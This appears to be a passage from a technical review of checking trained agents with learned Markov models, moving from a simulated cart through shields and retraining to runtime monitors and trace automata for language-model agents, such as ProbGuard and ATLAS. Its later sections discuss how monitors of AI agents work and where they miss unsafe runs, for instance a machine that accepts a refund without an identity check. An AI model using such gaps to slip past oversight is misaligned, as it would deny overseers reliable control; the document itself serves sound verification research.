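In all three experiments, the researchers already had a model. Pranger and colleagues name learned models as future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of their method on a learned model since. The closest work is *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns MDPs during training to block risky actions and uses PRISM to compute how safe the final policies are. It does not use the learned MDPs to decide where to query a finished agent.

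A learned model would make the bounds less reliable. The upper bound on the probability of failure assumes that the agent takes the worst action in every state where it has not yet been queried, and recordings of a trained agent contain the least data about those actions. If a bad action was tried only twice and went well both times, the state would appear unimportant in the model, and the program might never query the agent there. Interval MDPs would guard against this.

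Querying the agent is also harder with a learned model. Each state in the grid corresponds to a specific input for the network, but a state of a learned model usually has only a label, such as "wet" or "cluster 7", which stands for many different readings.

### When one state hides several actions

Suppose half of the wet patch is damp and the other half is soaked. The cart lands on each half equally often, but the model has one label for both.

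| Floor | Crash risk of a slow step | Crash risk of a fast step |
|---|---|---|
| Damp | 1% | 2% |
| Soaked | 9% | 58% |
| Average in the model | 5% | 30% |

The averages are the figures in the cart's table, which a learner would find from recordings with random actions. Suppose two agents both drive fast on dry floor. The careful agent drives fast on damp floor and slowly on soaked floor, while the faulty agent does the opposite. Both drive fast half the time in the model's wet state, so the tester cannot distinguish them using the model alone. The next table shows what the tester would conclude from four ways of dealing with this.

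| Method | Careful agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| True crash probability | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Action frequencies | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Action left open | 1.2% to 6.0% | 1.2% to 6.0% |
| One representative reading | 1.2% or 6.0% | 1.2% or 6.0% |
| Separate labels for damp and soaked | 1.2% | 6.5% |

### Counting how often the agent takes each action

The easiest remedy is to give the network all the recorded readings that belong to a state and count how often it outputs each action. This requires no new runs. The analyst then treats the agent as if it chose actions at random in those proportions.

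*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does something similar for a system that estimates its position from camera images. It replaces the camera and the neural network with a table of how often the network mistakes one state for another, and checks the resulting model in PRISM. The method assumes that the distribution of images stays the same after deployment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this assumption by estimating a separate table for each environmental condition.

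Counting is unsound because it treats the action as independent of everything else the label hides. For the two carts, it gives 3.9%, so the tester would reject the careful agent. It can also produce a false pass. If an agent drove fast on only 10% of its visits to the wet patch, but the floor was soaked every time it did, counting would give 1.8%, although the true figure is 2.4%.

Counting the outcomes that follow each agent's own actions would solve the problem here. In the wet state, 5.5% of the careful agent's steps and 29.5% of the faulty agent's end in a crash, and these rates give the correct probabilities. This amounts to learning a closed-loop model of each agent.

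### Leaving the action open

A more cautious analyst can allow every action the network takes anywhere in the state and compute the best and worst cases. COOL-MC supports this. In its taxi example, Gross and colleagues assumed that the fuel gauge could not distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. They allowed any action the agent would take at any of those levels, which gave lower and upper bounds on the probability of the event they were checking.

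Those bounds are sound because the taxi's model still tracked the exact fuel level, even though the agent's view of it was coarse. With a learned model, both the model and the agent's view are coarse, and the bounds can fail. For example, the faulty cart's true risk is 6.5%, above the supposed worst case of 6.0%. The worst-case calculation uses the average risk of a fast step on wet floor, 30%, but this agent drives fast only where the risk is 58%.

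For the bounds to be sound, the model has to overestimate the possible outcomes as well as the possible actions. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this when the system's equations of motion are known. Each state of their model is a box, a range of values for each sensor. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, splits the box into parts in which the network always takes the same action. For each part, it calculates a new box that contains every reading the system could produce next. A model checker may then choose freely among the parts, and Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability it finds is at least as large as the true one. The method requires the motion to be predictable apart from faults with known probabilities, such as a motor that sometimes ignores a command.

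Bacci and Parker's later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extends the method to agents that choose their actions at random. They use an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest probability with which the network can choose each action anywhere in a region. If this range is too wide, they sample 1,000 readings from the region, find the cut that best separates different behaviour, and split the region there. The resulting model is an interval MDP.

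The shape and size of the regions strongly affect the bound. In one task, the agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 63%. With octagonal regions, it was 0%, which proved the agent safe, and the calculation took 33 minutes instead of 30.

| Regions in the car task | Widest range allowed for an action's probability | Merging of overlapping regions | Upper bound on failure | Time |
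|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 8.4% | 85 minutes |
| Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 7.8% | 60 minutes |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 minutes |

All four bounds are valid, so a high bound means only that the analysis was too coarse, not that the agent is dangerous. The main limitation is that only short runs can be checked. With three hours per calculation, Bacci and Parker could usually check no more than 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for a pendulum, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole for 195 steps, is far beyond that.

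When the system's equations are unknown, the outcomes have to be estimated from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) presents a method that learns an interval MDP with statistical guarantees from a black-box simulator. The method needs an upper limit on how sharply the system's response can change between nearby states. This limit could let a tester rule out a sudden jump in crash risk between two recorded grip levels, but for a machine that skids or collides, it may be too high to be useful. The method uses the model to design a new controller, so a tester checking an existing network would still have to add bounds on the network's actions.

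### Choosing one reading to represent the state

Another remedy is to give the network a single typical reading, such as the centre of the cluster, and assume that it acts the same way throughout the state. For the wet patch, the network's output then depends on whether the centre is damp or soaked. If it is damp, the faulty agent outputs "slow". The calculated risk is then 1.2%, so a cart that actually crashes in 6.5% of runs passes.

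*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) comes closest to verifying a neural network on a model learned from recorded data. It uses an MDP that other researchers had estimated from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The MDP's states come from clusters of similar patients, and each action combines a dose of fluids with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. The network receives 47 measurements, which Gross took from the centre of each cluster.

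Gross trained an agent that reached the highest survival probability possible in this model. He then removed inputs one at a time to see which ones affected its decisions. The agent relied mainly on the doses it had already given and much less on how the patient's condition was developing, a weakness that a survival rate would not have revealed.

The survival probability is weaker evidence. The agent was trained and checked on the same model, so any error in the model would have affected both steps. The agent also saw only cluster centres. A real patient's measurements never match a centre exactly, so the check does not cover how the agent would respond to them.

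Developers can remove this last gap by changing the agent instead of the model. If the deployed software replaces every reading with the centre of its cluster before the network sees it, the network has exactly one action per state and the lookup is exact. COOL-MC can analyse such agents. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) goes further and trains the network on regions instead of individual readings from the start. The simplified policies of Delgrange and colleagues also have one action per state. However, an agent changed in this way can no longer react to differences within a state, so the careful cart could not tell damp floor from soaked floor. Developers would have to measure how much this reduces performance.

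### Splitting the states

Separate labels for damp and soaked floor give the right answer for both carts. In general, a tester can group the recorded readings by state, find the states in which the network's output varies, and split each one along the line that best separates the outputs. The tester can leave a state unsplit if the importance ranking shows that the choice made there hardly matters for safety.

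Splitting alone is not sound, because the recorded readings may miss a small area where the agent acts differently. It also leaves less data for each state. Splitting by the agent's actions doesn't guarantee that the crash risk is uniform within each part. For example, if an agent drove slowly everywhere on the wet patch, this rule would never separate the damp areas from the soaked ones.

Vinzent and colleagues developed a sound way to use such divisions for planning problems that have a complete formal description. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), their method groups states by a set of yes-or-no conditions and proves that the agent cannot reach an unsafe group. The method needs access to the network's internals, and a person has to supply the conditions, which adds considerable work.

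Agents with memory are even harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what the network remembers. Some researchers have also divided the network's memory into a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the number of states grows exponentially with memory size, so the approach works only for small networks. Marzari and colleagues add that an analysis can raise false alarms if it includes memory contents that no real sequence of observations would produce.

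### Verifying the network directly

A network verifier needs neither labels nor recordings. It can prove, for instance, that the cart's agent never drives fast at any grip level below 0.3, including levels that no run has produced. Marzari and colleagues describe two main ways to do this:

- A solver searches for an input in the given range that leads to a forbidden action. If it finds one, the tester has a concrete example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.
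- A faster method calculates limits on the network's outputs over the whole range of inputs. If these limits exclude the forbidden action, the property holds. If they don't, the result is inconclusive because the limits are usually too wide, so the program splits the range and tries again on each part.

In the survey's benchmarks, programs that compute bounds scaled better with the number of properties than exact solvers did. Other programs map the region of inputs where a network chooses wrongly. For a Lunar Lander agent, three approximate programs of this kind found about 75% of that region in 12 to 85 seconds.

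None of these results gives the probability of a crash, because a large region of wrong choices may be almost impossible to reach, while every run may pass through a tiny one. Marzari and colleagues classify most mature tools as "step-wise" for this reason, and report that methods that verify whole runs still lack standard benchmarks.

Direct verification complements a learned model because a verifier can determine whether the agent takes the same action throughout a state, which the model leaves open. K-means clusters suit this check because the readings closer to one centre than to any other form a region with flat sides, which a tester can describe with the linear inequalities that standard verifiers accept. This remains true if the features are weighted sums of the sensor values. For each cluster, the verifier would either prove that the network always takes one action or return a reading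 for which it takes another, which shows the tester where to split the cluster.

A few hundred such checks look feasible for the small networks in these control tasks, and they would make the agent's side of the Markov chain exact. The transition probabilities would still come from recordings and be averaged over all the readings in a cluster, so an agent that tends to enter the cluster at its dangerous edge could crash more often than the chain predicts.

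## Acting on a failed or passed check

Suppose the model checker predicts that a cart that always drives fast will crash in 6% of runs, when the limit is 2%. Either the agent is dangerous or the model is wrong. The tester replays the predicted failure on the real system or a simulator to find out which.

### Replaying a predicted failure

In a deterministic system, replaying a predicted failure once shows whether it is real or "spurious", the term used in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021). In a probabilistic system, the predicted failure is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. For the fast cart, this set contains only one path, from dry floor to the wet patch to a crash, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

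If the model's 6% crash probability is correct, the chance of seeing no crash in n runs is 0.94ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 49 runs. A tester who sees no crash in 49 runs can be fairly confident that the model overstates the risk. One crash shows that the failure is possible, but not that the agent breaks the 2% limit. An agent that crashes in 1.2% of runs meets the requirement, yet has a 45% chance of crashing at least once in 49 runs.

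It takes about 200 runs to distinguish a 6% crash rate from the 2% limit. In that many runs, an agent with a 6% crash rate has a 92% chance of crashing at least eight times, compared with 5% for an agent exactly at the limit. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. If the tester can place the cart directly on the wet patch, nine runs give a 96% chance of at least one crash, but they don't show how often the cart reaches the patch on its own.

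If the crashes recur at about the predicted rate, the agent needs correcting. The model can show whether a better agent is possible. For the cart, the safest policy crashes in 0.99% of runs. If even that policy crashed in more than 2% of runs, retraining could not help, and the developers would have to change the cart, the floor or the requirement.

If the crashes don't recur, the tester can compare the replays with the model step by step. The cart may reach the wet patch less often than predicted, in which case more data will correct the model's estimate. Or the agent may slow down on some readings for which the model has a fast step, which means the label is too coarse. Either way, the tester adds all the replays to the data for relearning, including those that matched the prediction.

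Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, automate this process for logged data. Their first model records only whether the unsafe condition holds. When a model checker finds a violation, a hypothesis test on the real system limits the probability that it is spurious. If the violation appears spurious, a classifier looks for another condition on the logged variables that would rule it out, and the program learns a new model that includes this condition. One of their test cases was a real water treatment system with 25 sensors and 26 software variables, far too many to include from the start.

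Testers can look for failures before the model is finished. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) checked every intermediate model during active learning of deterministic systems. Where this approach found a bug, it needed on average 3.4% of the queries required to learn the full model. With a limited budget, it found 94% of the safety bugs in one set of benchmark programs, so stopping early can miss some.

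### Retraining from the failing situations

Training an agent for longer may not correct it, because an agent that nearly always fails in some situation rarely has a success there to learn from. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) makes this argument about language models.

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, give the agent the successful examples it lacks. They first test the agent from boundary states, where it can still avoid failure. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines successful runs to produce varied examples, and the program keeps the parts near the failed tests. Retraining mixes these examples with the agent's own runs, gradually raising the share of examples from zero to a half so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. They then train the agent for another 5,000 episodes and repeat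 the tests.

On level 3 of Super Mario Bros., the first round of repair removed almost all the test failures, but the agent still earned little reward because it kept failing at a point the tests didn't cover. A second round, with examples from near that point, raised the reward and kept the failure rate low. On level 4, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the agent became less safe overall. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of the five repetitions. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training didn't make the agent safer on either level.

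The study also repaired an agent that had to cross three rooms containing lava, reducing its share of failed tests to 0.62%. The text gives the share before repair as 16%, but the chart's scale implies about 1.6%, so the improvement was probably less than threefold.

The failures on level 4 show why a repaired agent has to repeat the whole set of tests, and the failures on level 3 show why it also needs new ones. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes a method for robots that adds variety by making small changes to observed failure scenes in a simulator and generating corrective runs from them. The method also keeps the data from earlier rounds in the training set. A learned model could also supply corrective examples, since a model checker can use it to compute the strategy most likely to reach the goal from the failing state.

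Recordings of failures are not enough by themselves to improve a policy. *LEAF* (2026) trained robot policies to imitate both successful and failed runs, each labelled with its outcome, and then conditioned them on the success label. One policy solved 2 of 31 held-out tests within three attempts, compared with 7 when trained on successes alone. Another solved 1, compared with 6. The total amount of training was the same, so the policies trained on both kinds of run also had less practice on successful ones.

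### Blocking risky actions with a shield

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and add a shield, a filter that blocks risky actions while the agent runs. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues compute a shield from a learned MDP. For each action in each state, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe for the next two steps if the agent takes that action and then the safest one available. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than 0.95 times that of the safest action in the same state.

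On the cart's wet patch, the probability is 0.95 for a slow step and 0.70 for a fast one. The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the shield blocks the fast step. On dry floor it allows both actions. The cart that always drove fast now slows down on the wet patch, which reduces its crash probability from 6% to 1.23%.

However, this kind of shield doesn't enforce a limit for the whole run. The shield would allow a third action on the wet patch that had a 9% crash risk and otherwise the same outcomes as a slow step. An agent that used this action and drove fast on dry floor would crash in 2.2% of runs. The tester therefore has to verify the agent and the shield together.

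Tappler and colleagues tried their shields during training on 24 slippery grids with pits, in three layouts of eight sizes each. Each time they learned a new model, they ran the agent 1,000 times to count its falls. They plot these counts but don't give the exact numbers.

| Layout | Without a shield | With a learned shield |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag: the direct route passes close to pits | In the two largest grids, the agent still didn't reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes | Fewer falls on average from the fourth size up, but results in the largest grid varied widely |
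| Slippery shortcuts: the best routes stay further from the pits | The agent learned safe routes by itself | Hardly any difference |
| Walls: obstacles block the shortest route | In the largest grid, the agent didn't consistently find a good policy in 30,000 episodes | Considerably fewer falls in the largest grid; a reliable policy after about 18,000 episodes |

In the three smallest zigzag and wall grids, the shield made almost no difference.

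The early shields gave little protection. The first came from a model with a single state and blocked nothing, and later ones treated untried actions as harmless. In the fourth zigzag grid, the shielded agent kept falling into pits until about episode 7,000, although the program had learned several models by then. A shield learned this way can block a dangerous action only after the recordings contain enough falls.

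Two steps of lookahead can also be too few. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a task in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of runs, but with 100 steps none were. On another task, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

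*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) enforces a limit for the whole run by giving the agent a risk budget. The cart starts with a budget of 2%. If it drives fast on dry floor, it reaches the wet patch one time in five, so its budget there can be up to 10%. This covers a slow step and the risk that remains afterwards, but not a fast step, which has a 30% risk.

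Their shield also uses confidence intervals instead of single estimates. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the limit. In the experiments, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from single estimates often missed it when there was little data. However, the interval-based shields led to lower reward, and sometimes there were too few samples to construct one. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs per evaluation, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

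A shield suits developers who can't retrain the agent, but it has to identify the model's current state while the system runs. It also inherits the model's mistakes. If the model's risk estimate for an action is too low, the shield may allow the action and a check on the same model may miss the error. New runs of the shielded agent are the best protection against this.

### What a pass allows developers to claim

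According to Wang and colleagues, a pass means that "the property is verified if the model is correct." The release record should therefore include both the result and the evidence that the model is correct. The table shows an invented record for a cart that drives fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property and threshold | At most 2% of runs that start on dry floor ever end in a crash |
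| Result | Estimate 1.2%; upper limit 1.7% with 95% confidence |
| Agent | Version 12, without a shield; a network verifier confirmed its action for all dry and wet readings |
| Data | Exploratory runs on the real floor: 5,000 fast steps on dry floor, 1,000 of which reached the wet patch; 1,000 slow steps on the wet patch, 50 of which ended in a crash |
| Accuracy evidence | In 500 fresh runs of version 12, the model predicted 100 arrivals on the wet patch and 6 crashes; the testers saw 104 and 7 |
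| Assumptions | The cart can't crash directly from dry floor; the risk on the wet patch doesn't depend on how the cart arrived |
| Changes that void the result | New network weights, tyres, sensors, firmware, labels or floor surface; a different starting position |

If the assumptions hold, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that version 12 crashes in at most 1.7% of runs under the recorded conditions. They should not call the agent safe in general or apply the result to another floor. They also should not present the 1.2% as an upper limit, because it comes from single estimates that could be too low.

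The record can also state in advance which operating results would lead the developers to withdraw the agent. Eight crashes in the first 200 runs would be a reasonable trigger, because an agent with a crash rate at the 2% limit has only a 5% chance of crashing at least that often.

Developers should also record how many agents they checked. If they test 20 unsafe agents with separate sets of trial runs, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Checking more agents doesn't raise the risk of a false pass if the model's confidence limits hold jointly for all its transitions, because limits that are right for every transition are right for every agent. The limits in the table cover only the two kinds of step that version 12 takes, so checking other agents would require wider limits or more data.

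### Checking a retrained agent

Retraining can change an agent's action in any state, including states far from the failure the developers wanted to fix. The pass for version 12 is therefore no evidence that version 13 would pass. With an environment model, the developers can repeat the calculation for the new agent's actions, but a closed-loop model requires new recordings.

An environment model can be reused for a new agent only where it has enough data about the actions that agent takes. Suppose version 13 drives slowly everywhere, which is the safest policy, but the recordings contain only 60 slow steps on dry floor. Of these, 6 reached the wet patch, 30 reached the goal and 24 stayed on dry floor. Version 13's estimated crash probability is about 1.0%, but the upper limit is about 3%, so it fails the check. The limit is high only because there is so little data, so the remedy is to record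 more slow steps on dry floor.

The tester should also check that the old labels still suit the new agent, in case it treats damp and soaked floor differently. If the developers trained version 13 on the model itself, the tester needs a model learned from separate data or fresh runs on the real system.

A change to the system can invalidate a passed check even if the agent stays the same. New tyres, for example, may alter every transition probability, and the tester can't assume they make the cart safer. Until the tester has new evidence for the affected transitions, neither the old pass nor a shield computed from the old model is valid.

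## Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model receives a task in words, writes a command, reads the text output and writes the next command. The commands might search a website, edit a file or issue a refund. A program called the harness gives the language model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the output.

Checking such an agent differs from checking the cart mainly in that the tester has to derive the labels from language, and that the learned model is usually closed-loop because the available recordings show one agent at work. The agent also has a memory, since the language model normally rereads the conversation before each command.

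### Turning commands and text into labels

Two runs of an agent built on a language model rarely contain the same text, so if the tester used the raw text, nearly every step would be unique, as with raw sensor readings. Suppose a customer-service agent must confirm a customer's identity before it pays a refund. The tester needs labels such as "identity confirmed" and "refund paid", and can ignore the wording of the messages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, gives similar examples, including whether the user has logged in and whether the agent has exceeded its budget.

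Fixed rules are the simplest way to get labels. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) label most steps with the name of the tool that the agent calls. For one coding agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories. Such rules are fast and always label the same step the same way, but they leave out details, such as whether a refund went to the right customer.

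Experts can also define the states by writing conditions that matter for safety. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a household robot's run by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Other methods derive the states from the recordings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) clusters steps by features such as the type of tool and the error code, while *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to find suitable conditions.

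Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, leave the whole task to a language model, which works in three stages:

1. It reads the steps of all the runs and proposes categories for the actions and for the outputs. An output's category records how useful the output was and what it concerned.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one output category.

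Labelling steps with a language model takes little human effort and adapts to each task, but the labels can be wrong. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are dangerous, and the model labels all of them dangerous, along with 1% of the harmless steps. About half of the steps labelled dangerous are then harmless. A tester should check a sample of the labels by hand, especially those that matter for safety.

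ATLAS used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to act and to label. If the model misinterpreted an output while acting, it might misinterpret it again while labelling. Testers comparing two versions of an agent also need to use the same categories for both, or a difference between the learned models may come only from the labels.

### What ATLAS learned from 20 runs

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on a security-testing agent, which looks for weaknesses in computers with their owners' permission. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, with at most 20 steps per run. They then used Alergia to learn a separate Markov chain for each machine. Each state represents an action and the kind of output it produced.

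A single successful run shows one way to complete the task. The chain for one of the machines showed analysts three further things:

- Every path in the model eventually led to success.
- After the agent had found the decisive weakness, it used it immediately only 30% of the time. Otherwise it kept exploring, although it already had the information it needed.
- The agent often wrote a malformed command after looking up information about users.

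The chain shows developers where to look, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept exploring. Some of the chains were too large to read comfortably, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also extracted smaller ones. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced one chain from 57 states to seven. An auditor could likewise keep only the shortest paths to a failure.

The chains also helped weaker language models. A program followed a small model's progress through the chain and suggested one action at a time. On the same 12 machines, this raised successful runs from 1 to 23 out of 60 for one small model and from 3 to 17 out of 60 for another. The chains must therefore contain useful information about which actions work, but as with CASTLE's strategies, this doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate.

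Twenty runs are too few to estimate the probabilities accurately. They contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state of the 57-state chain. If each of the 20 runs found the decisive weakness once, the 30% represents six runs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues consider Alergia's ability to recover hidden states from the history an advantage, but this also takes more data. With AALpy's default setting, the merge test would separate two nodes only if their frequencies differed by more than 0.61, even if all 20 runs passed through both. Most nodes have far fewer visits, so the chains probably have few states beyond one for each label.

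### Twelve public collections of runs

Cho and colleagues used much more data. Their twelve public datasets contain 184 to 8,337 runs each and cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and safety tests. The alphabets have 6 to 42 labels.

Their method arranges the runs in a tree, as Alergia does, but then merges all nodes that have the same last label. The resulting machines have one state per label plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 states. They measure fit using replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow before reaching a step for which it has no transition. Average replay fitness on held-out runs was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

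They compared their method with several others, including Alergia and RPNI, a classic algorithm for learning deterministic automata. RPNI needs examples of impossible runs as well as real ones, but recordings contain only real ones. On SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, RPNI's model had 59,510 states when it reached the two-minute time limit. Alergia's model had 35 states and the new method's had 25, with the same fitness. Across the datasets, Alergia's models had up to six times as many states as the new method's.

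The smaller machine isn't necessarily better for a safety check. The new method always merges two situations with the same label, whereas Alergia can keep them apart if they lead to different behaviour. The new method also deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless the state has no other exit. This removes harmless digressions but could also remove the only recorded example of a dangerous step.

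### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues found that fitness alone predicted whether a run failed no better than guessing. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.5.

Training a classifier on what happened in each state gave much better predictions. Its inputs included how often the run visited the state, how long the messages were, how often errors occurred and how unusual the transitions were. On the eight real datasets with usable outcomes, the AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.941. On ATBench, where runs are labeled safe or unsafe, it was 0.894.

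The automaton accounts for only part of the result, because message lengths and error rates come from the recordings. In one comparison on SWE-agent that used the same type of classifier, features for each state scored 0.813 and features of the whole sequence scored 0.793. On the same dataset, a simple early-warning rule had an F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, of 0.904. Flagging every run scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

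An AUROC of 0.894 is high enough to help a reviewer decide which runs to read first. But when a safe run is compared with an unsafe one, the safe run gets the higher risk score about one time in ten. The classifier also needs past runs with known outcomes, and it ranks individual runs instead of estimating how often the agent fails.

### One machine that fits four models

The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench contains runs of four language models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same tasks. For each of the benchmark's three domains, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' runs, and its fitness was 1.000 for every model. They conclude that the harness, with its tools, tasks and prompts, shapes the structure of the behaviour more than the language model does.

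The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the method keeps every transition that occurs at least twice in the data, so a machine built from four models' runs will fit all four almost automatically. Building a machine from one model's runs and replaying another's on it is a stronger test. The average fitness was still at least 0.962, so the four models used the tools in similar sequences.

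Part of the similarity is unavoidable. For example, a tool call is normally followed by the tool's reply, whichever language model wrote the call. However, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

They are much less reliable at noticing a missing step, which can be the whole difference between a safe run and an unsafe one. Suppose the refund agent's recordings contain only two kinds of run:

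- confirm identity, look up order, pay refund
- look up order, answer question

Both runs are safe. But the method merges the two "look up order" nodes, so the machine also accepts "look up order, pay refund", an unsafe run that skips the identity check. This run gets a perfect fitness of 1.

Cho and colleagues tested this kind of change by deleting single steps from real runs. The table shows how often the machine still accepted the whole run, along with the results for failure prediction.

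| tau2-bench domain | Fitness on another model's runs | Accepted after one deletion | AUROC, same model | AUROC, another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 23% | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.972 | 20% | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 39% | 0.956 | 0.905 |

Not every deletion makes a run unsafe, but the results show that a good fit does not prove that an agent performed every required step. Cho and colleagues also built separate machines from successful and failed runs on tau2-bench, and the two had the same structure, differing only in their frequencies.

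Testers cannot use a fit this loose to distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one. The frequencies and other features can help, but they depend more on the language model. A classifier trained on one model's failures was less accurate on another's, and its AUROC for the worst pair of models was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Testers who replace the language model therefore need new runs, even if the old automaton still fits perfectly.

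### ProbGuard's error bound

ProbGuard monitors an agent while it works and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It computes this probability from a Markov chain learned beforehand. The learning procedure repeats these steps:

1. It runs the agent and converts the run into a sequence of states. Each state is a combination of true and false answers to the experts' conditions.
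2. It counts the transitions between states.
3. It estimates the probability of going from state i to state j as (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ). Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times this happened, nᵢ is the number of recorded transitions from i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the experts consider possible. Impossible transitions get a probability of zero.
4. It stops once every state has enough visits for the chosen error ε and confidence 1 − δ.

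The added 1 gives every possible transition a nonzero probability, even if no run contained it. If a state has 40 visits, three possible next states and no recorded step into danger, the estimated risk is 1/43, or 2.3%. This is a more cautious estimate than zero, but it is well below the 95% upper limit of 7.2% for the same 40 visits.

The stopping rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε. For a chain with m states, each state needs

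nᵢ ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²]

visits. B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the final result. With four states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, a state that leads to two others equally often needs about 300 visits. If B is 10, it needs about 30,000.

For the household robot, B ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated that the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For a self-driving system, where B was at least ten million, they dropped the added 1 and used a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked. This guarantee would require 185 to 1,016 runs.

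Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains they tested. Still, when the monitor warned the household agent of a predicted danger, unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7%.

Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is far too large for a requirement like the cart's, because an estimated risk of 1% could mean a true risk of 11%. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes roughly 100 times as many visits.

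The bound also assumes that the recorded runs are a fair sample of the agent's future work, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The robot's conditions may violate the second assumption. If it must not leave the stove on for ten minutes while it is away, one minute away and nine minutes away are the same state, although the robot is much closer to breaking the condition after nine. More runs would not correct this, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor abstraction.

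Testers can look for such errors in the recordings. Tran-Truong and Le check whether a chain that remembers the last two states predicts the runs sufficiently better than one that remembers only the last. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a test of whether earlier history still affects what happens next. In a software sandbox, the test found no such effect in any of the 15 cases it could test. After the researchers removed the condition that recorded whether a confirmation had taken place, the test found an effect in four of seven cases. The paper warns that the test can show that a set of conditions is inadequate but cannot certify that it is adequate.

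### Audits and approval

These models suit audits because an auditor mainly wants to know what an agent tends to do and where it goes wrong. For example, Cho and colleagues found two main kinds of failure in SWE-agent. In 44% of failed runs the agent got stuck, typically editing the same code repeatedly, and in the other 56% it finished early with a solution that didn't work. The two kinds probably need different remedies, which an auditor couldn't tell from the failure rate alone.

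Comparing two machines requires similar amounts of data for each. The machine built from SWE-agent's failed runs had 60 transitions, while the one built from its successful runs had 16. The difference may mean that failing agents behave more chaotically, but there were also about five times as many failed runs, so rare transitions had more chances to appear.

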